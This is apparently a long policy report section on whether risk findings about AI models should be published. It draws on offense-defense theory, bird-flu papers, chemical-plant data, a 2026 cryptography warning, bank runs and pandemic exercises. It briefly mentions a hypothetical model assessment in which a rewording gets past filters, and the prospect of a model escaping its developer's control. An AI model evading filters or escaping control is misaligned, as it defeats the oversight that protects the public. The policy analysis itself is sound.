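Amodei's plan would require an assessment when training or internal use begins. This would cover unreleased models, but a model can't be tested at the start of training, so the assessment would have to be a forecast based on the previous model. Requiring a full report before anyone at the company may use a model would also make the rush to finish the report happen earlier.

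A regular schedule, such as the three to six months Anthropic has set for its risk reports, avoids most of the hurry, but officials have to judge today's model partly from evidence about the last one. That is reasonable if models improve gradually and companies build in stronger safeguards than they currently need, but less so if one model helps to build the next within weeks. The schedule would therefore need an exception requiring companies to report promptly on any internal model far more capable than those they sell.

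California and New York already have the quarterly schedule, but not the provision for exceptions. California's law refers to a summary of "any assessment", so a company that has not assessed an internal model since its last summary may have nothing new to send. If it does send a summary, a few officials in Sacramento will learn about a model that the public may not know exists. No one else will learn about it from the annual incident report or a records request.

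## Whether published findings help attackers more than defenders

A description of a weakness can help both those who would exploit it and those who would repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, tried to work out when each group gains more. They wrote after a debate about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both sides in that debate had borrowed their ideas from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually warns the software's maker before telling the public. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those ideas would work as well for AI.

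### What each side gains

Publication gives attackers little if they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe do not excuse a researcher just because another group is about to publish the same result, since every group could make the same excuse. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

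Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. Who is in the zone depends on what the publisher releases. Working code helps beginners, while a scientific insight mostly helps people who were already close to having it. In the Heron assessment, anyone could use the rewording that gets past the filters, but Heron's solution to the laboratory problem would be useful only to someone with a laboratory.

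Defenders gain from the publication of a weakness if they did not already know about it, can fix it, and can get the fix to everyone who needs it. A website's owner can change its code once for all visitors, but locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and apartment buildings use. He wrote that the only simple and completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing weaknesses was normal in his own field.

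Most of these points favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, computers install it automatically, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding any given flaw without help, since new flaws turn up all the time. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore see a reasonable case for publishing software flaws once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

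Publishing findings about biological threats often helps attackers more than defenders. Relatively few people could make the discovery independently, and a defence may take years or never arrive. Decades of work, for example, have not produced a vaccine against HIV. Instructions for making something dangerous may also be little help in protecting against it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example that nobody can use the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge to build a better bunker. But biological threats vary, and if doctors could develop a treatment reasonably soon after reading about a new one, that would be a reason to publish.

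Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They were thinking mainly of AI that imitates people. For example, criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no software patch can stop employees from trusting a voice they know.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue for what to look for, but they don't measure how often publication helps attackers more than defenders. They also leave out benefits of publication unrelated to security, such as holding a laboratory to account. Since their paper, AI models have become good at finding ordinary software flaws that programmers can patch, so an assessment of one model can now contain findings on both sides of the line they drew. Heron's testers could safely describe the flaw in the mail software a few months after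 its repair, but they might never be able to describe the laboratory problem safely.

### How long a secret lasts

The longer a repair takes, the more likely somebody else is to find the flaw before it is fixed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that outsiders have a steady 0.5% chance per day of rediscovering a secret flaw. The chance that they have found it after *t* days is 1 − e^(−0.005*t*), which is 26% for a 60-day repair and 97% for a two-year one.

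Announcing that a flaw exists while keeping the method secret will probably make outsiders look harder for it. Suppose this triples their daily chance of finding it, from 0.5% to 1.5%.

| | 60-day repair | Two-year repair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rediscovery before the repair, with no announcement | 26% | 97% |
| Chance of rediscovery before the repair, after an announcement | 59% | Almost 100% |
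| Average time an outsider holds the flaw before the repair, with no announcement | 8 days | 535 days |
| Average time after an announcement, if the repair is no faster | 20 days | 663 days |
| Repair time at which the announcement breaks even | 36 days | 602 days |

(The averages count a flaw that nobody rediscovers as zero days.)

With the short repair, an announcement more than doubles the exposure. To offset that, the maintainers would have to finish in 36 days instead of 60, which may be impossible if they are already working as fast as they can. With the long repair, outsiders will almost certainly find the flaw even without an announcement. Announcing it offsets the added exposure if it shortens the 24-month repair by about four months. That seems achievable when thousands of organizations have to do the work and most of them do not yet know it is urgent.

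There are reasons to withhold the method even if outsiders will find it anyway. The table counts days, not the number of attackers who have the method. An intelligence service that rediscovers a flaw may use it quietly against a few targets, whereas publishing the method would give it to every criminal gang at once. Rediscovery also takes time, which defenders can use.

The weakest assumption is that others discover a flaw at a steady rate. Nobody knows the true rate for most flaws, and it probably rises as AI models improve, so keeping a flaw secret would help for less time.

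### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should print the results. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to print the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government was to set up a system for sharing those details with scientists and health officials who had a legitimate need for them. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September, three months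 before the board gave its advice.

The government never set up a channel for sharing the details selectively. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred full publication after a delay, partly because such a system would have had to satisfy the laws of many countries and nobody could build one quickly. The American board met again in March, read revised versions of both papers, and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both were in print by the end of June.

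The board had changed its mind about both the risk from attackers and the benefit to defenders. It now thought the papers would not immediately enable anyone to misuse the research, and the revised text showed that Fouchier's airborne virus had been less deadly to the ferrets than many people had assumed. The board had also heard new evidence that knowing the genetic changes could help health agencies watch for dangerous viruses in birds. These are the right things to consider on Shevlane and Dafoe's account, but critics doubted the board had considered them fairly. Michael Osterholm, a member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to the government that the agenda and speakers had been chosen to produce the result.

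People on both sides still cite the case, but it gives little support to either. The board decided that these two papers were less dangerous and more useful than it had thought, at a time when its preferred compromise was unavailable. It did not decide that dangerous biology should generally be public. No known attack has drawn on the papers, but very few people have the laboratory, the skill and the wish to carry one out, so we would expect none even if publication had raised the risk.

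Redacting details protects the public only if somebody has arranged to get them to the people who watch for outbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biological tests assume that trusted networks for sharing such details exist. In 2012, the lack of such a network was one reason findings were published in full after a recommendation to redact them.

### Worst cases at chemical plants

The people in danger from a chemical plant are easier to identify than the victims of a future pandemic, because most live nearby. A 1990 law led the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require plants holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals to estimate how far a cloud from the worst possible accident would spread and how many people lived within that distance. About 15,000 plants had filed plans with these estimates by 1999, and the EPA had intended to put the scenarios on the internet. By the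 EPA's figures, a worst-case accident at any one of 123 plants could threaten more than a million people.

The FBI and other security agencies objected that a terrorist could search such a database for the plants with the most people nearby. In August 1999 Congress kept the scenarios off the internet for at least a year and told the executive branch to estimate the added risk of crime and the safety benefit before writing permanent rules. Plants still had to explain their scenarios to their neighbours, usually at a public meeting.

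The two estimates appeared in April 2000. The Justice Department concluded that the risk of terrorists trying to cause a chemical release was "real and credible", and that posting the scenarios online would increase it. The EPA concluded that public disclosure would probably significantly reduce the number and severity of accidents by pressing companies to use safer chemicals or store less. The Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of pollution, was an encouraging precedent. The emissions that companies reported to it fell by nearly half in about a decade, though the register was not the only cause.

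Officials therefore had two conclusions stated in words, with no common unit for comparing them, and they compromised. From August 2000 the government opened at least 50 reading rooms, where a visitor who showed identification could read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, plus those for other plants that endangered the visitor's own area. Visitors could take notes but not make copies.

Each fact in the database remained available, but collecting all of them became very slow. At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read the entries for 15,000, while a neighbour worried about one plant needed a single visit. This cleverly favours defenders, since a terrorist choosing a target gains most from comparing plants, which a neighbour hardly needs to do.

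But journalists and researchers also need to compare plants, and the EPA expected comparison to create much of the pressure on companies. The rooms also did little for neighbours who did not know they had a reason to visit. A regulator could let hospitals read the Heron threat model in the same way, one part at a time, but there too the hospitals that most need it might never come. The protection would also be weaker today, because a group of visitors could give their notes to a language model and have it rebuild much of the list.

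### The cryptography warning of December 2026

In December 2026, AI companies made a similar choice about a weakness that may take years to repair. Cryptography protects messages, payments and passwords with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. Governments had already asked organizations to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

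On December 2, three American agencies announced in a joint statement, available on the NSA's website, that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies judged that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, and did not name any algorithm. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the same day the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer cryptographic methods. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, endorsed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

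Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account on December 5, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They told the public that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, that the US post-quantum standards did not share them, and that there was no immediate threat. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies moved up the deadline for switching their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

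Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On December 3 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and affected algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed but could not yet give all the details.

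This case is close to the long-repair column of the table. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and the companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, so they evidently expected others to find the weaknesses. The case for keeping the method secret is also stronger here than for most software flaws. The maintainers of the mail software need to know what Heron found to repair it, but a bank can replace its old cryptography without knowing what is wrong with it, because the replacement already exists.

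Still, the bank would like to know how much to hurry and which systems to change first. The British agency kept its existing timetable, under which organizations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. That is more than three years after the date Anthropic and OpenAI chose for themselves. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government explained whether the discoveries break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

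In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) argues that a rushed migration costs much more than a planned one and can take important systems down. NIST, the agency responsible for civilian standards, published one short statement late on December 3 and did not link to it from its home page or news pages. Most of the academic cryptographers who might have explained the matter said nothing, and Soghoian understands that those who knew the findings had been sworn to secrecy.

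Some of the confusion was avoidable. On November 30 Anthropic had published unrelated research on the mathematics behind the newer methods, and many readers thought the government's warning was about this research. The British agency corrected them on December 3, and the two companies on December 5. If the correction had been published on the first day, defenders would have known at once that the replacement methods were sound, and attackers would not have gained much.

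Announcing the weakness also gave outsiders clues about what it was. Soghoian describes how the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda tried to infer what the companies had found from the methods the NSA highlighted in its guidance. His guess may be wrong, but officials fear this sort of piecing together when they make the mosaic argument. The tripled rate of rediscovery in the table also seems plausible, since many clever people spent that week looking for the answer.

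### The fall in bitcoin

Bitcoin's owners authorize payments with a kind of cryptography that people thought might be affected. On the evening of December 2, Prince advised his followers to assume that the two most common families of public-key cryptography were affected. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell from about $59,300 shortly after his posts to about $50,900 the next morning, and that cryptocurrencies lost roughly $200 billion in value within 24 hours. Bitcoin had recovered to $54,264.75 when AFP filed its story, which The Korea Times published as *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026).

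On Friday Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, wrote that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers could efficiently solve anything a quantum computer can. OpenAI denied it that evening, but Bitcoin kept falling and early on Saturday reached $40,906.74, its lowest since January 2024, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). That low apparently came before Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement later that day, so traders were reacting to the government's warning, to hints from people who had been briefed, and to at least one false rumour.

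Investors also had other reasons to sell. Bitcoin had been falling since thieves took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October (Cabral, 2026, *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*). By Saturday its price was about half what it had been on November 4, and roughly half of that month's loss came before the warning.

Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, treats the episode as part of a familiar pattern around AI breakthroughs. Investors lost money, but their losses are a poor measure of whether disclosure helped attackers. Investors can lose money on a warning that makes everyone safer, and nobody had demonstrated an attack on bitcoin. The losses do show that a partial disclosure can cost investors money even if the dangerous part stays secret, and that the amount depends partly on who talks. Prince's advice may have been sound for engineers,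 but he posted it where traders could also read it, and no official was there to explain how serious the matter was.

### When no system is at risk

Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed post-quantum signature scheme and the other on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so attackers had no target, while the people choosing new standards learned something they needed.

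Timing helped too. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at public attacks on cryptography, because the world is still choosing and testing its new methods. A weakness takes little work to fix if it is found before a method is in wide use, and people can trust a method more once it has survived the attacks.

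### Giving defenders the model first

A company can also give defenders a head start by controlling who gets the model that finds the flaws. In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected technology companies and organizations that maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. In September, OpenAI announced that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

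In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, giving defenders early access to a model widens the gap between what they know and what attackers know. This helps only if defenders then fix the flaws they find, and a model may find flaws faster than they can fix them.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a model finds 1,000 flaws at once, and that the rate of 0.5% a day applies to each separately. If nobody repaired any, outsiders would find about 260 of them within 60 days. A backlog like this weakens the usual case for disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument for publishing software flaws depends on quick patches, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may receive more reports in a week than they used to get in a year. If Anthropic published every flaw after a fixed 90 days, it would expose the users of programs that had not yet been patched, though waiting indefinitely would also expose them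 gradually as outsiders rediscovered the flaws.

Money and staff for repairs might therefore protect more people than any change in what companies publish. More than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In the meantime, a company could fairly safely publish running totals of the flaws its models have found and those that maintainers have repaired. Attackers would learn only that many flaws remain unrepaired, which any competent attacker already assumes, and everyone else could see how far behind the repairs are.

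## Whether published warnings cause panic or preparation

Investors sold bitcoin after the cryptography warning, and officials who withhold a frightening finding sometimes predict a worse reaction, public panic. If they are right, that may justify withholding even an assessment's overall conclusion, though attackers would learn very little from it. Supporters of publication predict that people who receive a warning will act on it. Fires, bank failures and pandemics provide evidence on both predictions, and surveys about AI provide a little more.

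### What disaster researchers found

Disaster researchers distinguish panic from fear. In *Panic*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2002) uses the dictionary definition, an excessive fear that leads to "extravagant or injudicious efforts to secure safety". Someone who runs from a collapsing tower is terrified but not panicking, because running is sensible. Survivors often use the word more loosely. After an airliner crashed in Little Rock in 1999, one passenger said that "panic set in", but then described trying with several other men to force an exit wider and letting six to eight people out before him.

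Panic is rare by the stricter definition. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the main American centre for disaster research, told Clarke that he could think of only a very few marginal cases of it in nearly 700 field studies. American researchers who studied the bombed cities of Germany and Japan after the Second World War found little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the firestorm in Tokyo.

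People in danger may be too calm. In 1977 a fire at a Kentucky supper club killed 165 people. Staff told the roughly 1,200 customers in one room to leave, and most lined up quietly at two side exits. Some screamed and pushed once smoke and fire came in, but Clarke found that panic probably caused none of the deaths. He also found that more people would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

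Clarke acknowledges that nobody has made a full survey of disasters, so there are no statistics on how often people panic, and in a later chapter, *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (2003), he says only that panic is rare "at least in the United States". The research also mostly concerns people in immediate physical danger, with others beside them to help, rather than people reading at home that Heron could help a gang attack hospitals. It gives good reason to doubt that readers would riot or trample one another, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would cancel an operation or move their savings.

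### Officials who fear the public

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utility's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was. According to Clarke, they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". He thinks such reassurance makes people distrust later warnings. The US Army, for example, said it could destroy its chemical weapons without any release, but then released mustard gas and sarin. People who remember that may not believe the Army when it next tells them they are safe or in danger.

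Clarke and Caron Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, distinguish between leaders who fear that the public will panic, leaders who cause panic, and leaders who panic themselves. A leader's panic can do more damage than a resident's, because leaders control the warnings, the police and the supplies. In *Fear of Fear* (2003), the risk communication consultants Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard use the phrase "panic panic" for what officials feel when they wrongly believe that the public is about to lose control. They later added the example of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, when some officials and experts who knew that a wave might be coming gave no warning because they feared a panic. (A warning might have reached few people anyway, since most countries on that ocean had no system for alerting a beach.)

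The White House has not cited fear of panic as its reason for stopping CAISI's reports. An official who did would need to describe what people might do and how it would harm them, since "panic" can mean anything from anxiety to a stampede.

### Runs on banks and shops

Bank runs are a better example for people who want to withhold risk assessments. On the evening of September 13, 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers queued outside its branches for days. British deposit insurance then covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so customers with more than £2,000 in the bank had good reason to withdraw their money.

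The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig had explained in 1983 how this happens. A bank lends out most of its deposits for years at a time and cannot repay everyone at once. Customers who expect others to withdraw therefore have good reason to withdraw first, even if they think the bank is basically sound. They can destroy the bank even though each of them is acting sensibly. This isn't panic under Clarke's definition, so the finding that people rarely panic should do little to reassure a bank regulator.

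Martin O'Connell, Áureo de Paula and Kate Smith studied British households' purchases in early 2020. They found that the surge in demand for goods such as toilet paper came mainly from more households than usual buying some, and much less from a few households buying large amounts. A small extra purchase is a reasonable precaution, but shops hold only enough stock for normal demand, so many small purchases at once can empty the shelves.

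The Northern Rock queues disappeared after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits on September 17. In both cases people feared that there would not be enough for everyone, and the guarantee removed that fear without hiding any facts. The same approach could work for some AI findings. Suppose Heron's testers discover that it can break into the payment systems of small banks. If they publish this without warning the banks, customers may move their money to large banks. If they tell the regulators and the small banks first, the announcement can include a repair date and a promise to cover any thefts. This is a reason to delay publication until the finding can be announced with a remedy, but it would justify permanent secrecy only if no remedy were possible.

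### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from governments, health services, local agencies and prisons across the United Kingdom spent three days rehearsing their response to a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, with a virus that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Public Health England, which ran the exercise, finished its report in July 2017. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the version the government eventually released, concludes that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

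The report contains 22 detailed lessons. Some organizations had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu. Local officials doubted that care homes could take the patients hospitals planned to send them. The report also criticizes the participants for relying on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about how the public would react. They had discussed mass burials and which patients to leave untreated without much evidence of how people would respond to hearing about either, so officials who worried about public alarm had not studied it.

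The government did not publish the Cygnus report for more than three years. In April 2020 Moosa Qureshi, an NHS doctor, threatened to sue for its release. The Telegraph had already reported that the findings were considered "too terrifying" for the public, according to The BMJ. The Sun soon printed leaked details, and on May 7 The Guardian published what appeared to be the full text, according to *NHS doctor considers further legal action after Cygnus Exercise findings leaked* (2020), by Qureshi's lawyers, Leigh Day. The report caused no obvious panic, but this is weak evidence that published warnings don't cause panic, because its readers were already living through a pandemic.

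Health secretary Matt Hancock released the Exercise Cygnus report on October 20, 2020, in a statement reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). A court had refused to let Qureshi's case proceed, but he was due to appeal in November. He dropped the case after the release, Dyer reported in The BMJ. He still believed the government held more material, and he obtained further documents after complaining to the information regulator, according to Leigh Day's *Exercise Cygnus documents finally disclosed following ICO complaint*.

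The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* says that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and that actions on all of them "have been taken forward". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, found in its *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) that 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020. Both statements can be true, since officials can take an action forward without finishing it.

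### What secrecy caused and what neglect caused

The people with the most power to act had the findings of the secret Cygnus report, so secrecy alone does not explain why Britain was unprepared. A committee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, and Prime Minister Theresa May called it the greatest risk the country faced. The main conclusion of Cygnus does not appear in the minutes. The committee set up a board to do the follow-up work and never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

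Publication does not guarantee action either. In 2010 Deirdre Hine published an independent review of the response to swine flu. Her leading recommendation was that ministers decide early in a pandemic how to keep their response in proportion to the risk. The Inquiry found that the government's 2011 pandemic strategy did not adequately consider this. The strategy was also public, and anyone could have seen over the next nine years that it dealt almost entirely with flu.

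Secrecy did more damage outside central government. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums in England and Wales, which plan for emergencies, took part in Cygnus. All of them were on the report's distribution list, but the Local Government Association, which represents councils, got the report only in 2020, through another organization's lawsuit. Nurses' leaders and private care homes could not learn from it. In October 2026 the Inquiry found that poor planning in local government had contributed to the pandemic's devastating effect on adult social care (Ford, 2026, *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry*).

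Exercise Alice, which few people have heard of, may be a better example of the harm secrecy did. The exercise, held in February 2016, simulated an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus much more closely related to the Covid virus than flu is. Participants discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people and agreed on 12 actions, one of which was to compare compulsory quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone. The Local Government Association did not learn of Alice until 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, told the Inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

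| Weakness in early 2020 | Who knew beforehand | What publication might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Care homes could not safely take patients from hospitals | Ministers, officials and the local agencies in Cygnus | Care homes could have planned for it, or objected. |
| No plan for quarantine on a large scale | The health officials in Exercise Alice | Councils could have started local plans. |
| Too few laboratories for mass testing | Public Health England and government modellers | Very little directly, since only national spending could fix it. Critics could have asked for the money. |
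| The board responsible for follow-up had stopped meeting | Its members and some ministers | Parliament could have asked why, though planning for a no-deal exit would still have needed staff. |

The last column is guesswork. Lloyd was speaking with hindsight, on behalf of an organization with its own reputation to protect. The Inquiry listed a lack of openness only as a "possible" cause of inaction, after competing priorities, bureaucracy and lost institutional memory, and said only that wider publication "may have triggered comment and response".

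South Korea and Taiwan prepared much better, mostly because they had suffered real outbreaks. After MERS killed people in South Korea in 2015, the country expanded its isolation wards and built up a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly increase testing. Written warnings prompt much less preparation than outbreaks do, and officials can reduce their effect further by withholding them from most of the people who might have acted on them.

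### Crimson Contagion

Between January and August 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of pandemic exercises with 12 states and many local agencies and hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new flu virus home from China, and it infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants disagreed about which federal agency was in charge. They also found that the government had too little money for a response and that American factories could not make enough protective equipment.

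The department's October 2019 draft report was marked not for disclosure. The New York Times published it on March 19, 2020, when many of the same problems were already appearing in hospitals.

Secrecy probably mattered less in the United States than in Britain. Publication in October 2019 would have given Americans about ten weeks before China reported the first cluster of Covid cases on December 31. That was enough time for a hospital to order more masks, but hardly enough for Congress to rebuild an industry. Some of the problems were also already public, including the government's failure to fully replace the masks it had taken from its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic.

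### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019, two American research organizations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand, which went on to have one of the lowest Covid-19 death rates among rich countries, ranked 35th.

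Enoch Abbey and colleagues (2020) looked at 36 wealthy countries and found that the overall preparedness score did not predict how well they did in the first months of the pandemic. In The Lancet, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) studied 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no useful link between preparedness scores and infections or deaths after allowing for differences such as age. They also found fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another.

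Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion. When they used estimates of excess deaths and adjusted for age, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. Without these corrections, countries with good laboratories and honest statistics can look worse than they are, because they record more of their Covid deaths and often have older populations. Some of the researchers had helped to produce the Index, but their corrections are reasonable. The Index probably measured something real, though it was a poor guide to how the two top-ranked countries would perform.

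The Index did not cause panic and, if anything, offered reassurance. President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference on February 26, 2020, as evidence that the country was ready. A politician who wants to reassure people will quote the overall rank, but the Index also concluded that no country was fully prepared, ranked the United States 175th for access to health care, and gave it the lowest possible score for public confidence in government. The Lancet study later found similar factors important.

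If a company publishes an assessment that rates every danger from its model "low", officials could easily quote that rating, and few of them would read the long report behind it. Publishing the detailed results along with the overall rating at least lets critics point to a poor result that the rating hides.

### The Inquiry's recommendations and Exercise Pegasus

In July 2024 the Inquiry recommended that the UK's governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevented it. It also recommended that they publish an action plan within six months, naming who will do what, and keep all the reports and plans in one online archive for everyone involved in emergency planning. The action plan addresses the neglect that followed Cygnus more directly than the report does, because it gives outsiders a list of promises to check.

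The British government accepted some of this. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), it committed to publishing the findings of its largest exercises unless there were "justifiable reasons not to, such as national security", a wider exception than the Inquiry's. It said publication could take up to 12 months, and it set no deadline for an action plan. Officials were still testing ways to build the archive. Scotland aims to publish lessons within six months, "to the extent possible", according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026).

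The first test was Exercise Pegasus, held on three days between September 18 and October 30, 2025. Participants responded to a new enterovirus from a fictional island (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 4th November 2025*, 2025). A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the exercise had mobilized 6,000 professionals in each phase, and that organizers had also run 16 focus groups and four population surveys, with 2,000 members of the public taking part (Westminster Brief, *Exercise Pegasus 2025*). This was an improvement on Cygnus, whose participants had guessed how people would react.

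The publication schedule is less impressive. The UK government planned a final phase on recovery for summer 2026, and its *Pandemic preparedness strategy* said the full report was due in winter 2026. That would be at least 13 months after the October exercise, which would miss both the Inquiry's three-month deadline and the government's own 12-month limit. If the deadlines are counted from the recovery phase instead, the report would meet the government's limit but probably still miss the Inquiry's deadline.

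Officials did use early findings from the exercise before then, in the strategy that replaced the 2011 one. But a local planner cannot tell from the strategy which weaknesses the exercise exposed, or whether officials left some out. The government could have published a report on each phase as it ended, and added the recovery phase later.

Preparation may depend more on funding than on when a report is published. A member of the House of Lords passed on feedback from local resilience forums that Pegasus had made their roles clearer, but that they could not afford to keep the staff they had trained for it. If that is right, a report published on time would tell the forums about weaknesses they already know about and cannot fix.

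### Two bank stress tests

Bank regulators have faced this problem acutely, because a warning about a weak bank can destroy it. In early 2009, during the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, American regulators departed from their usual confidentiality and decided to examine the country's 19 largest banks and publish each bank's results.

The regulators estimated how much each bank would lose if the recession got worse, and whether it would have enough capital left, meaning the money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. On May 7 they announced that ten of the 19 banks needed a total of about $75 billion more capital, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America.

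No bank run followed. The Treasury had already promised capital to any bank that could not raise it from investors by November, so depositors who learned that Bank of America was short of capital also learned how it would get more. Nine of the ten banks covered their shortfalls without new government money, and the tenth, the car lender GMAC, got capital from the Treasury.

Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino (2010), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, later studied share prices around the announcement. They found that investors had already worked out which banks would have a gap, but not how large each gap would be. So the test gave investors new information without shocking them. It is hard to say how much the test contributed to the recovery, because share prices had been rising since March and the government was supporting banks in several other ways.

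European supervisors published the results of a stress test of 91 banks in July 2010. Only seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Both Irish banks tested, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed. By the end of November, Ireland had agreed to an €85 billion international rescue, largely because of its banks, and in December the state took control of Allied Irish.

The European test was too easy. Investors mainly worried that a government might default, but the supervisors counted losses only on the government bonds that banks held for trading and ignored the much larger amounts that banks planned to keep. The supervisors also had no common fund to cover capital shortfalls. Each government had to rescue its own banks, and some could not afford to, so supervisors had a strong reason not to find large shortfalls.

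Silicon Valley Bank's collapse shows the danger of announcing a financial shortfall without a certain way to cover it. On March 8, 2023, the bank said that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and hoped to raise more than $2 billion from investors. It had not yet secured most of that money, and about 94% of its deposits were uninsured. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on March 9, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

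A remedy therefore gives frightened people something better to do than run, and makes it easier for the testers to be honest. If a government laboratory had money and engineers ready for hospitals that Heron could attack, it could publish a harsh conclusion without much fear of the reaction. Without those resources, officials may be tempted to hide or soften the conclusion, and the Irish example suggests that testers who soften a conclusion can lose their credibility within months.

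One weakness of the comparison with banks is that the problems described in AI assessments are harder to fix. Regulators could measure a bank's shortfall in dollars and cover it with money. Gaps in a hospital's defences take longer to close, and for some of the dangers in AI assessments, such as a model that might escape its developer's control, nobody yet has a reliable remedy to announce.

### Evidence about warnings on AI

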